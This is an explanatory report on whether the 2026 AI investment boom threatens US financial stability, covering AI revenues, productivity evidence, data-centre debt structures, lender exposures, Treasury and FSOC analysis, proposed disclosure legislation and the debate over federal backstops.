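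Most of this income existed before the AI boom and already pays for other things, so only the part that AI adds can help repay the $750 billion. To fill the remaining gap of about $290 billion, AI would have to raise those cloud and advertising sales by almost 40%. Meta's revenue grew by 26% in the year to September, and better AI for choosing advertisements probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Cloud sales can also overstate what AI earns from its users, because when OpenAI pays a cloud company with money it raised from investors, the cloud company records revenue that no user of AI has yet paid for.

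### Is AI making Americans more productive?

Studies of particular jobs have found that AI can help a lot, though not always. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. In early 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

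METR repeated the experiment with newer models and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less time to 9% more. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the largest gains. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date.

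Large gains on some tasks can add up to a small gain for the economy. If AI saves a fifth of the time on tasks that make up a tenth of all work, total productivity rises by only about 2%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reviewed data on investment, prices, jobs and AI use. The economists judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and thought the recent improvement in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists did most of their analysis by June 2026, so later progress could have changed these findings.

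Official productivity figures don't yet match Bessent's "1990s scenario". Output per hour grew by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. It has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026). That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947.

Productivity growth looked better in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6% between July and September, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot, and BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts the gain over the year to September at 2.1%. The yearly gain had been 2.9% in the first quarter, when *Q1 2026: U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) found early signs that a few large companies outside technology were benefiting from heavy use of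 AI. Bessent had forecast that AI would start to lift productivity in the first half of 2026, but national productivity growth slowed between the first quarter and the third.

If US growth returned to its 1990s pace of 3%, instead of 2.1%, yearly output would be about $300 billion higher in the first year and about $900 billion higher by the third. To collect $420 billion from American customers alone, AI companies would need nearly half of that third-year gain. Sales abroad would make this easier, but that is a large share for companies that compete with one another.

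AI may also raise productivity by speeding up research, though those gains would take longer to appear in the figures. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair, told a conference in November that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). In the same speech, Warsh warned that returns on the investment might disappoint.

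### Cheaper AI and growing demand

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question from a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If customers wanted only the same quality of answer, they would have to ask about 13 times as many questions each year to keep sellers' revenue steady.

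So far, customers have mostly switched to better models and given them longer tasks. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have risen by about $6 billion without price cuts and discounts. Falling costs also help sellers directly, because they can charge less per question and still earn the same amount from a chip that processes more questions an hour. Most firms still use little AI, so demand has a lot of room to grow.

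The risk for AI companies is that customers will pay high prices only for a model that is clearly better than the cheap ones, and such a lead may not last. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing partly because customers disliked GPT-6.2, its newest model. In the same weeks, Google's latest model gained users, and Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download.

Total spending on AI could therefore keep rising while individual companies fall short. This matters to data-centre owners because they depend on particular customers. The owner of a building leased to OpenAI needs OpenAI to pay the rent, however fast Anthropic grows. CoreWeave's shares fell by 12% on 4 December, as investors took in the news about OpenAI's revenue and a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive.

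## How could losses on AI spread through the financial system?

If AI companies disappointed their investors, people outside the industry could suffer in several ways. Lenders could lose money, households could feel poorer and spend less, and construction could stop. One AI company's troubles could hurt others, and AI companies' bonds could unsettle the market for government debt. Losses to lenders matter most to Bessent's claim that there is no systemic problem, but a recession could happen even if every bank stayed sound.

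### What the companies owe

Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for AI computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, and had more than $1.1 trillion of public debt outstanding, according to Federal Reserve figures published in November and reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed's count of new debt leaves out some private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), so the real total is higher.

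Forecasters had expected more of this borrowing to be private. In January the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bessent with a projection that by 2028 AI companies would raise about $200 billion from bonds and $800 billion from private credit funds. By late October 2026, cloud companies and data-centre developers had already sold almost $368 billion of bonds that year, according to 金融界. The bond sales help Bessent's case a little, because anyone can look up the price of a traded bond.

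Hyperscalers sold many of those bonds and are very unlikely to default, but their bonds can still lose value. In August a Meta bond due in 2066 yielded well over 7%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. If a 40-year bond pays 7% and investors start to demand 8%, its price falls by about 12%, even if the company has made every payment. A pension fund can usually wait for its money, but a hedge fund that bought the bond with a short-term loan may have to sell.

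Oracle is the weakest of the large borrowers. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB minus, one step above junk, while the company was on its way to becoming the largest non-financial borrower in the index of investment-grade bonds. Many bond funds can hold few junk bonds or none, so another downgrade would force some of them to sell Oracle's bonds at the same time. When General Motors and Ford were downgraded to junk in 2005, some hedge funds lost heavily, but other companies could still borrow.

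The $3 trillion in Lichtenberg's headline refers to future payments promised by seven large technology companies. They have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, such as take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the service. The Fed adds up these payments without discounting those due many years from now. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although at a 6% interest rate it is worth about $11.5 billion today.

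Adding the $3 trillion to the $1.1 trillion would also count some data centres twice, because developers often rely on a hyperscaler's lease to borrow. The lease protects the developer's lenders by shifting the risk to the hyperscaler's shareholders.

### Who pays for Meta's Hyperion data centre?

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is an example of how these deals work. In October 2025 Meta and Blue Owl set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns the site and borrows against it. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the vehicle and Meta owns 20%. According to the Senate letter, the two companies raised nearly $30 billion this way, mostly as debt.

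1. Meta agreed to rent the finished data centre for four years, with options to extend.
2. The vehicle sold about $27 billion of bonds, due in 2049, which it will repay out of Meta's rent.
3. The investment firm PIMCO bought about $18 billion of them, and other investors bought the rest.
4. PIMCO invests on behalf of pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers, who are the final lenders.

Meta could leave after four years, long before the bonds mature, so it gave a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit.

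As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tenant leaves when the vehicle owes $25 billion and the site would sell for only $12 billion. If the tenant has guaranteed a value of $22 billion, it pays the $10 billion difference. The bondholders recover $22 billion, a loss of 12%, and the vehicle's owners lose everything. Without the guarantee, the bondholders would lose $13 billion, more than half of what they are owed.

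Meta therefore carries much of the risk, although the debt isn't on its balance sheet. The senators object that this makes Meta look less indebted than it is and lets it borrow more. Days after the Hyperion deal became public, Meta announced a bond sale of up to $30 billion.

That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but the deal looks fairly safe for the financial system. The tenant is rich, and the bondholders can't demand early repayment. Blue Owl's investors, who can include public pension plans, would lose money before the bondholders did. New York's and Pennsylvania's plans have invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl infrastructure fund, according to the letter. The same structure would be much riskier with a neocloud as the tenant, because the guarantor might go bankrupt just when the lenders needed its money.

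### Loans secured on chips

Chips are worse collateral than buildings because they lose value quickly. Mallaby said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that an AI chip resells for about half its original price after three years. The table applies that rate to $10 billion of chips bought with an $8 billion loan, which the borrower repays in equal parts over five years. It also shows what happens if a glut halves second-hand prices.

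| Years after purchase | Still owed | Value of the chips | Value in a glut | Lender's loss if the borrower defaults in a glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $6.4 billion | $8.3 billion | $4.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Two | $4.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Three | $3.2 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Four | $1.6 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | None |

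At normal prices, the chips that secure a loan are always worth enough to cover it. In a glut, lenders lose the most on new loans, and companies have taken on much of the AI debt very recently.

Lenders have two further protections. A neocloud such as CoreWeave typically signs up a customer before it buys the chips, so the lender can rely on the customer's payments. Chip makers often guarantee the chips' future value, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). But these guarantees would be least reliable in a glut, when many lenders would claim on them at once while the chip maker's own sales were falling.

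### The banks and insurers behind the loans

Investors other than banks hold most of the riskier parts of data-centre debt. Lichtenberg lists the holders as high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (BDCs, US funds that lend mainly to smaller businesses) and other private-debt vehicles.

The largest US banks still have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved, including technology firms, developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electricity utilities. They would lose only a fraction of that in a bust, because some of the borrowers are as financially strong as Microsoft. Losing a tenth of it would cost them about $100 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, a hypothetical deep recession cost the largest banks about $550 billion and still left them with more than the minimum capital. This comparison slightly understates the risk,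 because an AI bust that also caused a recession would add ordinary loan losses to the AI losses.

Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told the podcast that he was much less worried about a systemic crisis than the comparison with 2008 would suggest. He said banks now have leverage of about 10, less than a third of what Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had, and BDCs have between one and two. The law limits most BDCs to $2 of debt for every $1 of their own money. A BDC at that limit has $3 of assets for every $1 of its own money, so the assets can lose a third of their value before lenders lose anything, compared with about a tenth for a bank.

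He also pointed out that insurers fund themselves with annuities that last 20 or 30 years, so they don't face the overnight withdrawals that destroyed banks in 2008. Apollo is a large private lender, so Sløk has an interest in making this argument, but the figures on leverage are broadly right.

Even when leverage is low at each step, the total can be high. For example, the owner of a data centre worth $100 million might borrow $90 million from a BDC that has itself borrowed up to its legal limit to make such loans. If the building's value falls to $60 million, the loan loses a third of its value. If all the BDC's loans do equally badly, the BDC loses all its own money, and any further losses fall on the banks that lent to it.

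Standards also vary between lenders. Mallaby said that people in the market spent half their time telling him their own deals were sound and the other half saying their rivals were cutting corners.

In May 2026, the European Central Bank modelled a scenario in which AI revenue disappoints and the losses pass through private credit. According to the summary in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), pension funds lose 5% to 6% of their total assets, insurers lose about 4% of theirs, and banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity. If an insurer had $10 of its own capital for every $100 of assets, a 4% loss would use up 40% of that capital. The insurer would still be solvent, but would probably lend much less for a while.

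### How much less would households spend?

People spend less when their shares fall in value. If shares lose $10 trillion and their owners cut spending by 3 cents a year for every dollar lost, demand falls by $300 billion a year, or about 0.9% of a $32.5 trillion economy.

The 3-cent figure is close to the best available estimate. In 2021 the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared parts of the United States where people owned more shares with parts where they owned fewer, and estimated an effect of 3.2 cents a year.

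The earlier comparison with the dotcom boom used a GDP estimate of nearly $33 trillion, which is also about right. Papadimitriou, Yajima and Zezza (2026), in *Economic Prospects for the United States*, a Levy Economics Institute report, expected government debt of about 128% of GDP in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, put that debt at $40 trillion in August, which implies GDP of a little over $31 trillion. With either GDP figure, the fall in demand is between 0.9% and 1% of GDP.

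US households could lose $10 trillion without an extraordinary crash. Their shareholdings were about 250% of their disposable income in late 2025, or very roughly $57 trillion, so a fall of about 17% would be enough. The table shows the effects of larger losses and other spending responses, as a share of a $32.5 trillion economy.

| Loss to shareholders | 2 cents per dollar | 3 cents | 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
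| $10 trillion | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| $20 trillion | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| $30 trillion | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

By this measure the autumn's losses were modest. Nvidia's $2.5 trillion fall in market value would reduce spending by about $75 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, even if Americans owned every share. Many other companies' shares were rising at the time.

Better-off households own most of the shares, and Pringle reports that they account for 45% to 50% of consumer spending. Shops and restaurants depend heavily on these households, which might spend less if share prices fell. They can draw on savings to limit the cuts, though, and some of the lost spending would have gone on imports rather than to American producers. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates to encourage other spending.

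Losses on AI shares threaten banks directly only if the shareholders have borrowed. In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

### If companies stopped building

AI investment rose by $193 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, while the US economy grew by $438 billion after inflation. *AI Investment Bubble Could Trigger US Economic Vulnerability, Warns Jefferies* therefore puts AI's share of growth at 44%.

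That figure overstates how much AI spending added to US output, because it includes imported equipment. GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on servers from Taiwan, GDP rises by only $4 billion. AI's share of growth in 2025 was 22% if half of the extra AI spending went on imports, and 11% if three-quarters did. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, thought AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth that year.

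The same correction also lowers the estimated damage to the United States from a collapse. Halving a $750 billion building programme would cut spending by nearly 1.2% of GDP. If half of that lost spending would have gone on imports, US output would fall by about 0.6%, and foreign suppliers would bear the rest.

The economy can slow even if AI investment only stops rising. An increase in spending from $500 billion to $750 billion adds $250 billion to demand, but if spending then stays at $750 billion, it adds nothing to growth the next year.

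Sløk worried mainly about the speed of the boom. He put data-centre building at about 1% of GDP, using a narrower definition than the one behind the $750 billion figure, and said it was expected to peak at about 3%. Fibre-optic investment rose only from about 0.5% to 1.2% of GDP, over several years. Spending that rises faster could also fall faster, though companies with half-finished buildings and signed contracts can't stop immediately.

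### A few tenants with many landlords

OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026. Oracle has to build much of the capacity first, and it is borrowing to do this because its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in the year to May 2026.

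If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have expensive buildings and too little rent to cover its debts. Its bonds would lose value and perhaps be downgraded to junk, and it would cancel orders for chips. The chip makers' profits would drop, along with the value of their stakes in other AI companies. Lenders to other data centres that OpenAI rents would then worry.

Many companies that rent out computing power depend heavily on one AI customer. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted future cloud sales. Microsoft could survive losing that income, but a smaller company with the same dependence might not.

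Suppliers' investments in their customers tighten these links. According to the Senate letter, Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, sells it chips, and has promised to pay through 2032 for computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. This promise helps CoreWeave if a single customer leaves. But if demand falls everywhere, Nvidia would have to pay for the unsold capacity at the same time as its chip sales fell and its CoreWeave shares lost value. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals also make it harder to know how much demand there really is.

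How much lenders lose depends largely on why a tenant fails. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing power and might well rent the empty data centres. Oracle would probably have to accept a lower rent, but most of its lenders would get their money back. If businesses instead decided they needed less AI, Oracle would have no replacement tenant.

### Do AI bonds push up government borrowing costs?

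Bessent had complained in the summer that AI companies were competing with the Treasury for buyers of long-term bonds. Ma quotes him as calling much of the corporate borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expected such high returns that they didn't care what interest rate they paid.

Investors can choose between AI companies' bonds and Treasuries. In August, a Meta bond with about four years left paid 0.41 percentage points more than a similar Treasury bond, for slightly more risk. The market strategist Ed Yardeni argued that AI bonds were so popular that the companies barely had to raise their premium over Treasuries, while the Treasury had to offer higher yields to attract buyers. By the end of July, though, S&P Global had noticed that hyperscalers were starting to pay a larger premium.

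AI companies' borrowing probably has a small effect on Treasury yields. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that each extra percentage point of government debt relative to GDP raises interest rates by about 0.02 percentage points. AI companies' $680 billion of new debt is about 2% of GDP, so if it competes for savings in the same way, it would add about 0.04 points. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by more than a full point between October 2025 and October 2026. A rush of very long bonds could have a larger effect for a few months, but oil prices, strong growth and a federal deficit of nearly $2 trillion are much better explanations for most of the rise. Mallaby thought Bessent had the problem backwards, because government borrowing was making AI data centres more expensive.

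Higher yields could do more damage through hedge funds. Almost a tenth of Treasuries are in the "basis trade", according to Sløk. A fund in this trade buys Treasury bonds and sells futures, which are contracts to deliver similar bonds later at a fixed price. The fund earns the small difference between the two prices, and it borrows heavily for very short periods to make that profit worthwhile.

Gains and losses on the bond and the futures contract mostly cancel out, so a rise in yields alone needn't hurt the fund. But if the market becomes volatile, the fund's lenders can ask for more collateral or refuse to renew their loans. The fund then has to sell its bonds, which pushes yields up further. Something like this happened in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks to calm the market.

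An AI crash would probably increase demand for Treasuries at first, as the sell-off of 22 October did. AI borrowing therefore strains the Treasury market more during the boom than it would in a bust.

### What have economists modelled?

In October 2025 Oxford Economics modelled two technology downturns in which investment slowed and share prices fell together. In the first, centred on the United States, US growth dropped to 0.8% in 2026, and world growth was 2% instead of 2.5%. In the second, harsher downturn, share prices also fell around the world, as they did in 2002, and stayed volatile for several quarters. World growth dropped to 1.7% in the model, and output in several economies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Mexico, was at least 1.5% lower by 2027 than it would otherwise have been.

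The slump in investment didn't happen in 2026. At the start of the year, analysts expected the four largest hyperscalers to spend $480 billion on AI, and by October the companies' own forecasts of total capital expenditure came to between $720 billion and $740 billion. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter, and the main summer forecasts for the whole year ranged from about 2% to 2.3%. Technology shares fell in the autumn, but too late to change the year's growth much. The 0.8% result is therefore untested. If anything, a similar downturn starting in 2027 would be worse, because companies have far more spending to cut.

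Papadimitriou and colleagues ran a much harsher test in July 2026. They assumed that from the third quarter of 2026, private spending would slow as it did in the 2007–09 crisis, and that share prices would fall by as much as they did then. They kept government policy and foreign demand the same as in the baseline.

| US growth | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.95% | 2.27% | 2.26% |
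| Stress test | 1.63% | −0.99% | −0.61% |

By 2028 the economy in the stress test is about 6% smaller than in the baseline, a loss of roughly $2 trillion a year. Tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises, so government debt reaches 145% of GDP even though Congress passes no stimulus.

This is a useful estimate of what another crisis like 2008 would cost, but it isn't evidence that an AI crash would cause one. The economists built the collapse in spending into the model as an assumption, and they describe the exercise as a stress test, not a forecast. They also assumed that the Federal Reserve would not respond, which is unrealistic for a crisis of that size. In 2008, the Fed cut its main interest rate almost to zero.

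### Recession or systemic crisis?

The combined effects on households and construction could cause a recession. A $10 trillion fall in share values and a halving of AI investment would together reduce US demand by about 1.5% of GDP, in an economy growing at about 2%. Some people who lost their jobs would then spend less too. But this would be a recession like the one in 2001, and lower interest rates could help.

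A systemic crisis needs lenders that have borrowed heavily and have to repay quickly. The Fed's November report gives a mixed picture of lenders, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Yicai. Banks held near-record capital and relied less than in 2022 on deposits likely to be withdrawn suddenly, but they had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose. Hedge funds' leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for most of it. Leverage at the largest life insurers was also high by historical standards.

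Investors were already withdrawing more from BDCs than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. Those limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, which makes a sudden collapse less likely. But an investor who needs cash and can't get it from the fund will sell something else, perhaps shares or bonds with no connection to AI.

The most important unknown is how the holders of the riskiest AI debt finance it. Pension funds and insurers using long-term money could lose several hundred billion dollars over a few years without a panic. A smaller loss could do more harm if the holders had borrowed overnight or from banks. The banks' $1 trillion total doesn't show this because it combines safe loans to companies like Microsoft with loans to the private credit funds that would take the losses.

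## What have the Treasury's own analysts found, and what can the Treasury do?

Some of the Treasury's own analysts have been more pessimistic about AI than Bessent. In July 2026 NOTUS obtained a draft report in which career staff warned that an AI downturn would cause shocks throughout the economy. They had written it for Bessent, Kevin Warsh at the Federal Reserve and other financial regulators, and they expected it to become public eventually. The draft had been complete for weeks and was awaiting formal approval.

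It is unclear whether the Treasury ever approved, changed or released the draft. The US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) mentions a discussion of what AI means for capital markets but does not mention the draft.

### The draft's findings

The analysts found that AI companies were more deeply embedded in the economy than dotcom companies had been. A few firms dominate the industry and have close ties to one another. They rely heavily on private financing and have put much of it into data centres that need years of growth to pay off.

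According to the draft, a downturn could start if funding for data centres dries up, productivity gains fall short, or companies fail to make money from their products. Electricity shortages, supply problems and geopolitical tensions could also hold the industry back. The analysts expected a downturn to affect stock markets, private credit, utilities, chip makers, cloud providers, the companies that finance data centres, big banks and hedge funds.

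Yet they thought the immediate crash would be milder than the dotcom one, because the leading AI companies are older and more profitable than the dotcom firms were, with healthier balance sheets and less speculative share prices. Growth would still slow as businesses spent less and investors became nervous.

Banks kept lending through the dotcom crash, so a milder crash doesn't sound systemic. The analysts worried anyway, partly because fewer individual investors have backed AI, so more of the losses would fall on institutions. But this weakens the financial system only if the institutions have borrowed, and NOTUS reports no estimate of their debts or of the losses. Many households also own AI shares indirectly, through index funds and retirement accounts.

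A Treasury spokesperson told NOTUS that the findings were unvetted and did not represent the department's policies or views. The official position was that AI would be "a key driver of America's new Golden Age". "Unvetted" is fair, since nobody has approved the draft, but it doesn't show that any of the findings are wrong.

### How far the draft contradicts Bessent

Bessent and the analysts agree about the strength of the largest companies. They differ more about what depends on those companies' success.

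| Question | Treasury draft | Bessent in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the leading companies sound? | Yes, more so than the dotcom firms | Yes, they are the world's most profitable businesses |
| Does the dotcom comparison hold? | Partly, because AI also needs continued funding and fast growth | No, this is not Pets.com |
| Will the spending pay off? | Uncertain, and failure could start a downturn | The people running the companies believe in the technology |
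| Is there a danger to the financial system? | Yes, if AI falls short of expectations | He sees no systemic problem |

The last row is less contradictory than it looks, because Bessent was describing the present and the analysts were describing what would happen if AI disappointed. A bank can be healthy today and still fail if house prices fall. In the reported remarks, Bessent never said what he expected to happen to lenders if the boom ended, which is the question the draft tries to answer. He was one of its intended readers, but it is unclear whether he had read it by October.

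### What Treasury staff told the regulators in March

Bessent's view is much closer to an official briefing he heard on 25 March 2026. The *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026) show that Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the council's staff work, told members that the financial system was stable, that banks had plenty of capital, and that markets were working normally. She also said that share prices were high, that investors disagreed about how much AI would earn, and that the boom "raised questions about leverage".

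Skinner said hyperscalers had so far mostly paid for construction with their own cash, though they might be starting to use public and private debt too. The council's Systemic Risk Committee, a group of staff from its member agencies, had recommended watching that debt, along with obligations that might not be fully visible on balance sheets. By October, the briefing's description of the funding was out of date because Meta was spending more cash than its business brought in.

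Luke Pettit, another Treasury official, explained why he thought banks were safe from losses in private credit. By his figures, a company worth $100 million has typically borrowed $45 million from a private credit fund, and the fund has borrowed half of that, $22.5 million, from a bank. The company would have to lose more than three-quarters of its value before the bank lost anything. The bank also has a claim on the fund's other loans.

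This is a good argument for ordinary corporate loans, but data centres often carry more debt. If a fund lends $90 million against a $100 million data centre and borrows half of that money from a bank, the bank is at risk once the data centre loses 55% of its value. That is still a large fall for a building, but chips lose nearly that much in three years without any crash. A bank that lends against chips therefore needs the borrower to repay quickly.

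The calculation also relies on funds valuing their borrowers correctly. If the first company were really worth $50 million instead of $100 million, its value could fall by only 55%, not 77.5%, before the bank lost money.

Pettit acknowledged that the exact amount banks had lent to private credit was unknown, though regulators could estimate it from banks' regular filings. He said the Treasury had no material concerns about life insurers, which had been buying more private loans, but would keep monitoring them.

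### The senators' demand for data

Two months before that briefing, on 22 January, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith wrote to Bessent in his role as chair of FSOC. They asked him to open a formal investigation into who would lose money if AI companies could not pay their debts, and to confirm by 13 February that it had begun. The Senate Banking Committee published the letter.

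They cited forecasts that AI companies would spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres by 2028 but could supply only $1.4 trillion themselves. About half of the rest would come from private credit funds. Another $350 billion would come from private equity and other sources, and $150 billion from securitisation, which means pooling loans or rents and selling investors a share of the payments. Bond sales have since exceeded the forecast.

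The senators' main complaint is still sound. AI debt is spread across banks, insurers and funds, and each regulator sees only some of it. For example, a bank's supervisor can see that the bank has lent $2 billion to a credit fund but may not know how much of the fund's money is in data centres or which other lenders the fund owes.

The Treasury "failed to confirm" that it would investigate, according to *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026), a Senate Banking Committee press release for a bill that Warren and Blumenthal introduced that June. In March, the Systemic Risk Committee had recommended monitoring published debt figures, which partly met the senators' wishes but was a much weaker step than ordering lenders to let their accounts be inspected.

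The *AI Bubble Transparency Act*, a US Senate bill, would require the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that gathers data for FSOC, to order financial companies to report their AI investments. The office would have 180 days to issue the order. For each loan or bond, a company would have to name the borrower and report the amount, interest rate, term and collateral, as well as the borrower's total debts, including those off its balance sheet. Within a year, FSOC's chair would publish a report on how losses could spread, and the council would recommend ways to reduce the risk.

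The bill has two gaps. First, it lists many facts about borrowers but does not specifically require lenders to report how they fund themselves, which matters most for systemic risk. The office's director could add that question, and the public report would have to cover indirect exposure through other financial companies. Second, the director could exempt any company with less than $500 million of AI investments. If a hundred exempt funds held $400 million each, the count would miss $40 billion.

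Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the public report would not have been due until June 2027. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. But the Treasury doesn't need a new law to collect the data, because the Office of Financial Research already has the power to compel it. The Federal Reserve's November figures covered some of what the senators asked about, but not how the riskiest lenders had financed themselves.

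### What FSOC can do

Besides collecting data, FSOC can recommend new rules and put individual companies under Federal Reserve supervision. It can make recommendations in its annual report or through a formal process under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the council. It rarely uses the formal process.

FSOC's strongest power is to designate a financial company that isn't a bank, which places it under the Fed's supervision and stricter safety standards. The council can do this if the company's failure or activities could threaten US financial stability. By law, finance must account for at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets. FSOC could therefore designate a large private credit firm or a life insurer, but not OpenAI, Meta or CoreWeave, however much they owed.

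The council has designated only four such companies, all in 2013 and 2014, and none is still on the list. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) recount how the insurer MetLife won a court case against its designation. The court found that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, or considered what supervision would cost the company. FSOC later took the other three off the list itself.

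In March 2026, at the meeting where it received the AI briefing, the council voted unanimously to propose making designation harder. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the proposed path as longer and narrower. The council would first try to deal with a risky activity through the agencies that already regulate it. Before designating a company, it would have to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely the company was to fail. It would also tell the company what to fix and give it time to do so. The council had not finalized the guidance by mid-July.

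Addressing an activity has an advantage, because if FSOC restricts only one lender, that lender's business can move to a rival. The test of how likely a company is to fail is more worrying. AIG was still rated AA minus two days before its rescue in 2008, so a council applying that test might well have left AIG alone.

A low chance of failure need not rule out designation, though. If a company's collapse would cost the country $500 billion and supervision costs $200 million a year, supervision is worth it as long as it lowers the yearly chance of collapse by at least 0.04 percentage points. But nobody can measure so small a change, so the result of this calculation would depend heavily on the council's assumptions.

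### FSOC's record on AI

Bessent announced an FSOC working group on AI at a meeting in December 2025. One of its tasks was to study risks from the boom, including a mismatch between how much companies invest in AI and how much customers use it. Its other two tasks were to help regulators adopt AI and to find rules that discourage financial firms from using it. At the same meeting, Bessent criticised "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" and urged agencies to remove such rules.

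The council has since done more in public on AI adoption than on the AI boom. The council and the Treasury held four roundtables with industry, the last on 19 May 2026, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026). At one in April, participants discussed cyber insurance and ways for small firms to experiment with AI. FSOC (2026) planned to use the discussions to recommend ways of removing "barriers to innovation", but none of this work would help a regulator identify lenders to a neocloud.

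FSOC approved its latest annual report on 11 December 2025 and was planning the next one in July. The report treats AI as both an opportunity and a potential risk, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FSOC*. Bessent also used it to change the council's approach. Earlier reports had described almost every major market as a vulnerability, but he said the council was now "tuning out the white noise", in a statement quoted in Lofchie's *Treasury Secretary Links Financial Stability to Growth*.

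Bessent has a point, since a list of nearly every risk gives regulators little idea of where to look first. But it is hard to know in advance which risks can be left out. In 2006, a report that concentrated on the largest and most obvious risks might have omitted subprime mortgages.

### Promises of no bailout

If AI companies could not repay their debts, the government would have to decide whether to help. The question became public on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, and she replied, "Exactly."

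A backstop of this kind is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Suppose a company would pay 9% interest on a $10 billion loan without a federal guarantee and 5% with one, saving $400 million a year. Taxpayers receive none of that unless the government charges a fee, and they owe the lenders up to $10 billion if the company fails.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Gizmodo. But the senators' letter quotes a request OpenAI made to the White House before Friar's remark, for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" of government support.

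David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and that if one company failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Quartz reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, also opposed a bailout.

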